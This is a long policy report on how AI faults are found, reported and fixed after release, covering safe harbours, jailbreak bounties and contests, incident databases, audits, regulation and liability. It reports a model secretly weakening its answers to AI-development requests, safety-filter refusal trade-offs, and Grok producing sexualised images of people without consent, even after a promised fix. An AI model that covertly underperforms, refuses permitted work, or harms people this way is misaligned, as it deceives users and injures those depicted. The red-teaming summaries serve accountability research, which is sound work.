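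Companies have good reasons not to hand over the conversations. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and someone whose story is unusual can still be identified after their name is removed. Companies also don't want competitors to learn who their customers are. Stein and Dunlop add that government scanning of private chats would limit political freedom, especially in countries that are becoming more authoritarian.

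Researchers often need only statistics, not the conversations behind them. The UK's Office for National Statistics receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies and publishes it for economic research. An AI provider could publish how many questions it receives on each medical subject in each language, leaving out counts so small that they might identify someone. Researchers could also send their analysis to the provider, which would run it on its own servers and return only the results. Outsiders would still have to trust that the provider had counted honestly, unless an auditor could inspect the records.

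### The risk of a ban or a lawsuit

Researchers who test whether a model will break its rules may have to break the provider's rules themselves. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate faults. A ban can abruptly end a project, and even a few bans can make other researchers cautious. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. According to the brief, at the time of the study, which covered GPT-4, researchers had to wait for replies from unresponsive access programmes or risk losing their accounts.

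US law adds to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, penalises access to a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring criminal charges under the act for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who checks a model for racial bias isn't obviously doing security research. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account.

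Advocates of a safe harbour usually ask developers to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and not to shut their accounts. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from terms of service that would interfere with it. The company also agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for getting around technical protections, and to make it known that the research was in good faith if someone else sues. Researchers must avoid harming people and use what they learn mainly to make the system safer. Those who withhold findings until the company pays may lose the protection.

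The statement covers only systems that the company owns or controls. A hospital software firm could adopt it and still be unable to protect someone who tests the Anthropic or OpenAI model inside its product. The statement also doesn't explicitly commit the company to keeping an account open, although the exemption removes the most likely reason for closing it. An automatic abuse filter might still suspend the account of a pharmacist who asks 80 questions about overdoses, before anyone on staff sees her explanation.

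Protection for outside researchers remains patchy in 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of nine developers' bounty programmes, only Meta's entry mentions a safe harbour. It applies to researchers who act in good faith and follow all of Meta's rules. The programme covers only privacy and security faults, such as ways to extract training data. xAI's bounty excludes the model's behaviour. CyberScoop's report on HackerOne's statement named no AI developer that had adopted the statement.

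In its disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. It also expects them to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. That rule is a poor fit for a model that gives a different answer each time, because a researcher may have to trigger a fault dozens of times to prove it exists. The rule suits ordinary software, where one demonstration can prove that a check is missing.

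### Four organised searches

Developers can avoid much of this legal trouble by inviting people to attack their models under agreed rules. The table compares four such searches.

| Search | Who took part | What they examined | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private bounty, results published in 2025 | 183 people, by invitation | An early version of its constitutional classifiers | About 3,000 hours over two months | No universal jailbreak |
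| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, open to anyone | A later version | About 3,700 hours in a week | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Contest by Gray Swan and AISI, 2025 | Nearly 2,000 people | 22 AI agents | 1.8 million attempts in about a month | More than 60,000 successes |
| OLMo exercise at DEF CON, 2024 | 495 people | One open model and its safety filter | 200 reports in two days | $7,400 in rewards and changes to the documentation |

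Constitutional classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on examples generated from a written set of rules about what to allow. In the private bounty, which offered up to $15,000, no participant found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The public then broke a version of the defence within a week, which seems to be strong evidence for opening a search to everyone.

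But Anthropic had changed the defence. The early version refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. The later one was much cheaper, and its refusal rate on ordinary traffic was only 0.38 percentage points higher than that of a model without the filters. These changes may have made it easier to beat. The task had also changed. The public faced eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels, and learned from an automatic grader whether they had passed each one.

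Even without these changes, the two results would differ less than they appear to. One of the 339 people in the public challenge found a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 invited testers had also had a one in 339 chance, there would have been a 58% chance that none of them found one. In a fair comparison, both groups would have had the same filters, questions and grading. The two results do show that 3,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak did not guarantee that none would be found in the next version.

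Gray Swan and AISI ran a broader contest in which people tried to make agents from several developers break their rules across 44 scenarios. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Everyone attacked the models under the same conditions, so the organisers could compare developers. They found that larger or more capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

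The organisers at DEF CON gave hackers very little direction because they wanted to learn what people would report. They had written deliberately ambitious claims about OLMo and invited the hackers to prove them wrong. Most participants tried to get past the safety filter. One, who had a background in policy research, noticed that OLMo's documentation could be read as supporting its use for legal advice, and showed that its advice was sometimes wrong or invented. Nobody had forbidden OLMo to give legal advice, so a contest with a fixed list of forbidden acts would probably have missed this fault.

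The rewards affected what people looked for. On the first day, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for evidence of a systematic one. Participants could mass-produce single jailbreaks, so the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of that day. The stricter rule frustrated one security engineer, but he learned to build a proper case and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early small payments.

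### One report, from discovery to triage

A good report needs evidence of a pattern. Suppose the pharmacist asks a chatbot in Tamil how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old, and it answers with an adult dose. A screenshot would prove only that this happened once. At DEF CON, the judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because the reports gave another example of a known kind of failure without showing a pattern.

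She therefore asks the same question in Tamil 40 times, each time in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory turned off, and gets the adult dose 12 times. She also asks it in English 40 times and always gets the right dose. The failure rate is probably between 18% and 45% in Tamil and, by the rule of three, below 7.5% in English. The developer can also use these figures to decide how many times to try the question. At the observed failure rate of 30%, an engineer who tried it five times in Tamil would have a 17% chance of seeing only correct answers and might close the case. With 20 tries, the chance falls below 0.1%.

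The pharmacist should send all 80 answers, including the good ones. Twelve failures in 40 tries is a much more serious fault than 12 in 40,000, and a developer who sees only the failures can't tell which it is. The DEF CON system recorded every prompt and answer so that participants couldn't select only the bad ones. In several cases, the judges found that the records didn't support the participant's argument.

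She also has to identify exactly what she tested. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, since local laws differ. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, the API or other companies' products. Most forms have a field for only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. The pharmacist should add the time of each test, any settings she changed, and the correct dose with a source for it.

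The report then goes to triage, where reviewers decide which reports to handle first. The judges at DEF CON asked whether a fault mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The last question is hard to answer if a developer has never stated what its model should do with medical questions in Tamil. It also lets a developer respond to a report by changing the documentation instead of the model. After the report about legal advice, the OLMo team changed the documentation to rule out that use. This may warn careful users, but the model could still give the same advice. If a developer responded to the Tamil report in the same way, the model could still give the wrong dose.

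Triage can also reveal faults that the reporter never suspected. While processing the DEF CON reports, the judges discovered that the safety filter was more permissive than they had intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal itself.

To judge these reports, somebody at the developer has to be able to read Tamil and know about children's medicine. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation that can't judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse. That would be honest, but it would deny Tamil-speaking parents help that English-speaking parents get. Hiring a pharmacist who reads Tamil for a few hours a week seems better if the developer can afford it.

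### When several models share a fault

Suppose the pharmacist tries two other companies' chatbots and gets the same wrong dose, perhaps because all three models learned from the same web pages. She now has to fill in three forms. The reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues studied have between 7 and 53 fields and classify faults in different ways. There is little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors, so if she tells only one company, the other two chatbots will probably keep giving the wrong dose.

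A researcher who finds a fault in a smaller company's product may have no official way to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Where channels existed, conventional security faults were in scope 91% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for made-up answers.

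Software security already has organisations, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, that pass reports between companies and can help them agree on when to publish. Timing matters when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because the first company to announce a fix may show attackers what to try on the others. A wrong drug dose in a model's answer needs less secrecy, and the pharmacist who reports it would want every provider to know that day.

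FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built, lets a person write one report and send it to several developers, security agencies and databases. Only six fields are required. Reporters first answer three questions about whether the fault has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing evidence of such material can be a crime, so the form directs people reporting it to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the files.

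FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default because a central collection of unrepaired faults would attract attackers. Security researchers have tried prototypes with real faults they had found earlier, and Longpre and colleagues used their comments to improve the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### What incident databases can show

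Reports to developers usually stay private, but anyone can read the AI Incident Database, a collection of harms and near misses involving AI. Journalists, users and researchers submit cases, and editors review them. The database held 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024 when Piao and colleagues used it. Other collections use different definitions, so their totals aren't comparable.

The database is most useful as evidence that a fault can occur outside a laboratory. It includes two incidents in which lawyers filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented. McGregor and colleagues had these incidents in mind when they ruled out legal advice as a use for OLMo. A developer could also turn each incident into a test for its next model. An entry's strength as evidence depends on its sources, and many entries rest on news reports or accusations. The titles of the two entries about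 lawyers include the words "reportedly" and "allegedly".

The number of entries in an incident database is a poor measure of risk. If a database recorded 50 incidents one year and 100 the next while people used AI three times as much, the recorded rate per use would have fallen by a third, but journalists might simply have lost interest and reported a smaller share of incidents. A company with many customers will tend to have more entries than a small one, even if its model is safer. As with complaints to developers, striking faults are also more likely to appear than dull ones.

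Piao and colleagues linked 320 of the incidents to 47 companies and found that most involved harmful or misleading content, while companies and academic researchers paid more attention to technical attacks. Companies may be neglecting the faults that hurt people most, or journalists may recognise an offensive answer more easily than a stolen model. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would need to know how often each kind of fault occurs in ordinary use, but for hosted models most of that information is in the providers' private records.

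## What makes a developer act on what outsiders find?

A developer can accept the pharmacist's whole report and still leave the Tamil answer uncorrected. Fixing it takes staff time that could go into the next model, and most of the parents who get the wrong dose don't know it is wrong, so they don't complain. Outsiders can give the developer a stronger reason to act by embarrassing it in public, switching to a competitor, bringing in a regulator or going to court.

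Complaints often get no visible response. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, whose editors began tagging official responses in 2023, and only 48 entries had one. Even that figure is an overstatement, because 97% of the tagged reports lacked the public acknowledgement the editors were looking for from whoever built or deployed the system. Many instead recorded the reactions of victims, parents and lawmakers. Others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, such as one who met criticism of the sepsis model by saying that hospitals could tailor it themselves. Companies can repair faults without announcing it, so these figures don't show how many were repaired. But someone who reports a fault and then searches the public record will usually not learn whether anybody fixed it.

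### Naming the companies

The best before-and-after evidence on publicity is old and concerns a simpler technology. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. The audit ran products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (sold as Face++) on portraits of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of lighter- and darker-skinned people. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

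The companies received a version of the paper on 19 December 2017 that left out their names. The published version named them and appeared in February 2018, along with an article in The New York Times. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage of faces each product got wrong.

| Company | Named in the first audit | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
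|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7 | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6 | Not measured | 22.5 |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM 66 days after it received the paper and the others after about six months. Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but their overall error rates were close to what the named companies' rates had been before the audit.

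The table does not establish that naming a company makes it repair its product, mainly because the 2017 entries for Amazon and Kairos are blank. Nobody tested them that year, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose the two companies at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so Kairos knew about the problem without having been named. With only five companies, almost any difference between them could explain the result.

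There is some direct evidence that the audit mattered, though. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their updates, and the largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group for which the audit had found the most errors. IBM already had better results when the paper came out, so it had started work while the findings were still private. The companies knew the findings would be published, and that may have been enough to make them act.

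The second test was also necessary to find out how good the repairs were. IBM ran its own version of the audit, counting only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of 17%. The repairs were narrow, too. In 2019 a US government institute tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

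*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) follows language models over time, although it doesn't test the effect of naming anyone. Facchini had models decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while changing only the founder's name and university. In September 2025 all four models tested gave more money to founders from elite universities. A year later two of the models had been retired and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth still had its old name, but the advantage it gave to elite graduates had shrunk by about a fifth. The replacements had the same bias to different degrees, and one showed it mainly in whether it invested at all.

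Developers can replace a model without repairing it, which makes it harder to tell whether a complaint has worked. If the pharmacist repeats the Tamil question a year later, she may be testing a different model, and a better result could be a response to her report or a side effect of retraining.

### Two quick reversals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with secret limits on using it for AI development, which worked by deliberately weakening the model's answers. The company gave up the secrecy the next day. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours. The critics included Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and a former Anthropic researcher. They argued that a tool should either do what a person asks or openly refuse.

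Anthropic changed its policy late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction, but users would now see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and programmers using the API would be given a reason (Fortune, 2026). Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the openness but wanted the company to drop this kind of refusal altogether.

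Users can't easily check whether that repair held, because a deliberately weak answer looks much like an ordinary bad one. They can see the new notices but can't confirm that all hidden weakening has stopped. They learned of the original fault from Anthropic's disclosure rather than from using the model. The company had described it in the model's 319-page system card, which somebody read on the first day. If Anthropic had left it out, users might have kept blaming themselves or the model for poor results.

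Meta backed down almost as fast over Muse Image, a model it built into Instagram and its AI app in 2026. Anyone could mention a public Instagram account and have the model make new pictures from that person's photographs. Account holders were included unless they changed a setting, and many learned this from other users explaining how to opt out. Meta removed the feature within days and said it had "missed the mark".

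A columnist in The National gives Meta little credit, arguing that a company with its record on privacy should have foreseen the reaction. That seems right, and Meta didn't need an elaborate test to foresee it. The same column notes that Meta's AI chief celebrated a rise in the share price the day after the launch, so investors were not pressing for a change. Removing the feature ended the easy way to make a fake picture from an Instagram account, but anyone could still save a public photograph and upload it to another image generator.

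These repairs were quick partly because each company only had to undo a choice. Claude Code's customers waited about seven weeks for an explanation because engineers had to find three separate causes. Fixing Fable 5's biology filter took until August because staff had to retrain it. The Tamil dose is more like those cases. It didn't result from an executive's decision, so an executive can't reverse it in an evening, even under public pressure.

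### Customers who can leave

Customers have an advantage over critics because the developer wants their money. The advantage is greater when they can easily take their business elsewhere. A programmer can switch from Claude Code to a rival in an afternoon, but a hospital that keeps all its records in Epic's software can't leave that easily over a poor sepsis score. Epic released a better model in 2022, the year after the Michigan study, but the dates don't show that the study or Epic's customers prompted it.

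Business customers may get more information from developers than the public does. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, found that those selling mainly to businesses were consistently more open than those selling to consumers. Unlike a parent using a chatbot, who can only accept the terms, a bank can have its lawyers ask for documents before it signs a contract.

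The index tries to put pressure on companies by naming them. One of them, AI21 Labs, raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. But the average rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to about 41. The 2025 edition asked some new questions and covered some new companies, so not all of that fall is backsliding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The index attributes this to a shared incentive to avoid a low score but not to stand out with a high one. If so, a ranking may keep companies from scoring badly but do little to push them above the middle.

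Even large customers have little say over when a hosted model changes. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, in documents they can edit at any time. In both cases that could be checked, the provider had given less notice than it promised.

It is also unclear how much an incident costs a developer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that US-listed companies disclose to investors in their filings. When a company had not disclosed the relevant kind of risk, anyone reading its filings, including investors, couldn't tell whether the incident had cost it nothing or the company had chosen not to disclose the cost.

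### Three weeks of Grok

In late December 2025, the social network X added a button that let users edit photographs on the site with Grok, a chatbot made by X's parent company, xAI. People used it to undress women in photographs and put them in bikinis, and Grok posted many of the results in public. xAI could have undone the change in an evening, but it took much longer.

Campaigners and journalists counted the sexualised images Grok produced. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published an early analysis in January. Later that month the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok had produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times used a different definition and a slightly shorter period, and estimated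 that Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The estimates are far apart, but both are too large to dismiss the problem as a few isolated cases.

X began by limiting the tool on its site to paying subscribers on 9 January. That weekend, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. The same day, about three weeks after the button appeared, X promised to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The two larger counts came out a week later, so they can't have caused the change, though they gave regulators a measure of the harm. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January.

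The fix did not work, at least at first. After the announcement, Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 about two weeks later. With so few attempts, the fall from 82% to 67% could be chance. Rival chatbots refused the same requests.

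xAI therefore wasn't waiting for a scientific breakthrough. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international agenda for safety research known as the Singapore Consensus, describe the science of preventing image-based abuse as comparatively mature. What holds it back, in their view, is that developers don't adopt the methods or agree on standards. They make a similar point about AI incidents in general. Many were preventable with existing methods, and better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

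### What the law requires after release

Regulators pursued Grok largely under laws on online platforms and intimate images, which apply whether or not AI made the picture. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act in the United States has required platforms to remove an intimate image published without consent, including a fake one, within 48 hours of a valid request. An ordinary person can use that right without press coverage, but removing the picture doesn't prevent the tool that made it from making another.

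AI-specific laws put duties on developers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must keep assessing and reducing serious risks after release. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. California's narrower reporting law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

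| Rules | Event | Time to report after learning of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
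| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Suppose the pharmacist proves that a model gives the adult dose in 12 of 40 Tamil conversations. None of these deadlines starts, because the duty to report depends on an incident and she has shown only that harm is likely. If a child then goes to hospital and the developer learns that the model's answer was the cause, the European duty probably applies. California's still wouldn't, because its definition of an incident is aimed at catastrophic risks, injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The European duty to keep assessing risks starts earlier, but it also concerns large-scale risks, and a wrong dose in one language might not qualify.

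Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to tell whether the threat of a fine speeds up repairs. Copies that people have already downloaded would also make it hard to recall an open-weight model.

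The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or emergency triage. Their providers must have them assessed before sale, monitor their performance in use, and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) imagines a hospital triage system that its provider retrains every night for a month during a disease outbreak. The hospital's own engineers also alter it. The provider insists it is still the same system, while many clinicians think it has become a new one and needs a full and costly reassessment.

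That dispute affects repairs, because if a thorough correction might count as a new system, a provider has an incentive to choose a smaller one or to describe a large one as small. The EU could reduce this incentive by stating in advance which safety repairs qualify for a quicker review. It has some time to do so, since in July 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as triage and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

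### Taking a developer to court

A lawsuit lets one injured family force a developer to respond in court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company announced new protections for minors at about the same time. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. That autumn, with other families also suing and federal regulators asking questions, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for people under 18. The suit was part of the pressure behind that decision, a much larger change than Meta's, but the decision came more than a year after Garcia sued. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

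Courts can also change how people use a system when its developer does nothing. Richards and colleagues describe how Detroit police added safeguards to their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and one successful lawsuit. The police remained enthusiastic about the technology, and its maker did not have to change the software.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some of these cases easier to bring. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to show that the company was careless. A court can order the company to hand over evidence. The company can also be liable for a defect that appears later if it still controls the updates, as it typically does with a model it hosts.

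The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but not purely financial loss. The parents of a child harmed by a wrong dose could use it, but a woman who asked for too low a salary on a chatbot's advice would have to rely on discrimination law instead. She might also never find out that the figure was too low.

### Who gets heard

Critics of relying on public pressure point out that it favours faults that are easy to see and people who can easily get attention. The cases of 2026 partly support this. Fable 5's hidden limits affected very little traffic, but those affected included prominent researchers with large online followings. Muse Image could alarm anyone with a public Instagram account. Parents who ask about paracetamol in Tamil may outnumber AI researchers, and they have more at stake, but they can't start a public backlash over a wrong answer if they believe it.

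Richards and colleagues found tentative signs of the same pattern in the incident database. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages at members of the public in 2016, the company responded with a blog post promising to improve. It opened a formal investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Two cases from one company can't establish a rule, though the difference isn't surprising, since organisations have lawyers and contracts. *Whose Risks Count?* adds that incident databases miss what the press doesn't report and over-represent large, English-speaking companies, so people whom journalists overlook probably do worse than the entries suggest.

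*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how TikTok users worked out that the app was suppressing videos by people of colour and LGBTQ+ people. When a platform won't fix such a fault, users sometimes try to counteract it together. To do so, they need a community where they can compare what they see, which patients asking private questions about their health don't have.

Supporters of regulation reply that officials and judges can act for people who can't draw public attention to a problem themselves. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which is valid for up to a year. The requirement applies even if no rejected applicant suspects bias or complains. This kind of check would catch unequal salary advice, although the provider of the model inside the tool may change the model the week after the audit.

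In practice, officials also respond to news coverage. They investigated Grok after the outcry, and Richards and colleagues found some of the strongest demands for new laws in cases of fake nude images. At a New Jersey high school, parents organised, police investigated and lawmakers got involved, even though investigators had not recovered any of the pictures. A regulator that waits for such cases will mostly act on problems that journalists have already chosen to cover.

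A health regulator could ask every large chatbot the 50 most common questions about children's medicines in the 20 languages its residents speak most, and publish the wrong answers with the companies' names. Asking each question 20 times in each language would produce 20,000 answers per chatbot. At two cents an answer, that would cost $400, plus pay for the pharmacists who read them.

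## When can scrutiny after release replace testing before it?

A health regulator could check a chatbot's advice on children's medicines for $400 plus pharmacists' pay, without delaying a release. Tests like that are easy to defend. People argue about tests that delay a release, because users lose something with each day of delay and outsiders might have found the fault after release anyway.

### Weighing a test against a delay

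A test before release is worth its cost when

p · q · L > c + d · b

The left side is the loss the test is expected to prevent. A model has some chance of containing the fault (p), and the test has some chance of catching it (q). If both happen, the developer avoids the loss (L) the fault would have caused before anyone corrected it. The right side is the cost of running the test (c) plus the benefit people lose by waiting, which is the number of days of delay (d) times the benefit lost each day (b).

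The loss has two parts:

L = r · h · (t₁ + t₂) + K

Here r is the number of harmful uses a day and h is the average harm from each. Harmful uses go on for t₁ days until somebody detects the fault, and for another t₂ days until somebody repairs it. K is the harm that no repair can stop.

The table gives two invented cases. In both, the test is free but delays the release by ten days.

| | Mild fault | Grave fault |
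|---|---|---|
| p, chance that the model has the fault | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| q, chance that the test catches it | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| r, harmful uses a day | 20,000 | Counted in K |
| h, harm from each | $10 | Counted in K |
| t₁ + t₂, days to detect and repair | 6 + 14 | Makes no difference |
| K, harm that no repair can stop | 0 | $10 billion |
| L, total loss | $4 million | $10 billion |
| p · q · L, value of the test | $0.24 million | $50 million |
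| c + d · b, cost of the test | $5 million | $5 million |
| Decision | Release and watch | Test first |

The mild fault might be a model that writes broken spreadsheet formulas, costing 20,000 people a day about $10 each in lost time. The grave one might be a model that gives a criminal group the missing step in an attack. Repairing the model the next morning would not help, because the group would already have that step. The grave fault is 20 times less likely, but the test for it is worth about 200 times as much.

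Outsiders can shorten t₁ by finding faults quickly, and the developer can shorten t₂ by responding quickly. If both times were half as long, the mild fault would cost $2 million and the test for it would be worth half as much, but the test for the grave fault would be worth the same as before. Scrutiny can therefore replace a test when K is small and faults are found and fixed quickly.

Slow detection can make a test worthwhile even for a mild fault. The spreadsheet fault does $200,000 of harm a day, so it would have to last about 417 days to do as much harm as the test costs, and users would complain long before then. But if a model recommended lower salaries to women than to men and did the same daily harm, 417 days could easily pass without a complaint.

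The quality of the test matters just as much. If the grave fault appears in one in a million queries, 3,000 random queries have only about a 0.003 chance (q) of finding it. Testing for it would then be worth about $300,000, too little to justify the ten days. If red teamers could raise q to 0.95, the same ten days would be worth $95 million.

The formula assumes that the developer acts on what the test catches. If the developer would release the model regardless, the delay achieves nothing. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which can hold back a harmless model. Even after a clean result, whoever decides on the release should compare the remaining expected loss with everything people stand to gain from the model. In the grave case, a clean result would lower the chance of a fault from 1% to about 0.5%, leaving an expected loss of about $50 million.

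### When nobody knows the numbers

Developers rarely know p, but they may not need an exact figure. In the grave case, the test is worth its cost whenever p is above one in 1,000. Suppose one expert puts the chance at one in 100 and another at one in 10,000. On the second expert's figure alone, the test would be worth $0.5 million and the developer should skip it. If the developer trusts both experts equally, it should use the average of about 0.5%, which makes the test worth about $25 million, and run the test. The higher estimate accounts for almost all of that average, so a developer needs a good reason to dismiss it.

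Uncertainty about L has the same effect. Suppose the developer is 99% sure the mild fault would cost $4 million, but sees a 1% chance that somebody could use it to do $10 billion of damage. The expected loss rises to about $104 million and the value of the test to $6.2 million, more than the delay costs. A developer who considered only the most likely outcome would release the model at once.

The benefit of release is uncertain too. If each day of delay cost people $50 million instead of $500,000, ten days would cost $500 million, and the test for the grave fault would be worthwhile only if p were above 10%. Anyone can get the answer they want from this formula by choosing the numbers, so a developer that uses it to justify a release should publish the numbers it used.

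The best way to learn p and L is to release the model, but release also starts to make it harder to control. David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can still change a technology cheaply, but they don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time they do, many people and businesses depend on it, which makes changing it slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

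Both sides of the AI debate can cite Collingridge's dilemma. Supporters of early release can point to the dust, since no test of cars before their release would have covered traffic jams or suburbs. Supporters of testing can reply that by the time people understood those effects, they had built their towns around cars. Collingridge advised preferring choices that people can easily reverse if they prove wrong. For AI, that favours hosting a model before publishing its weights, and starting with a limited release. Neither makes p or L easier to predict, but both limit the harm from a mistake while people learn.

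### Who gains and who pays

Adding up everyone's gains and losses in dollars doesn't show who gains and who loses. The $5 million cost of delay might be a dollar for each of five million users, while the $10 billion loss might fall on a city where few people have ever used the model.

A regulator could give extra weight to harm that falls on people who gain nothing. In the mild case, it would have to multiply their losses by about 21 for the test to be worthwhile. If h, the dollar measure of harm, covers only medical bills and lost wages, an injury to a poor family's child will count for less than the same injury to a rich family's child.

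The test for the grave fault is worth $50 million to everyone together, but it is worth less to a developer deciding alone, because the developer pays only part of the loss. Suppose the developer is worth $1 billion. It can't lose more than that, so the test is worth only $5 million to it, exactly what the delay costs. If the victims have only an even chance of winning in court, the value falls to $2.5 million, and a developer that cares only about money will release the model untested.

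### Rules before, lawsuits after

Economists have studied a similar choice, between setting safety rules in advance and holding people liable for accidents afterwards. Liability differs from scrutiny after release because the threat of having to pay can make a company careful before anything goes wrong.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two systems by four factors: whether a public authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

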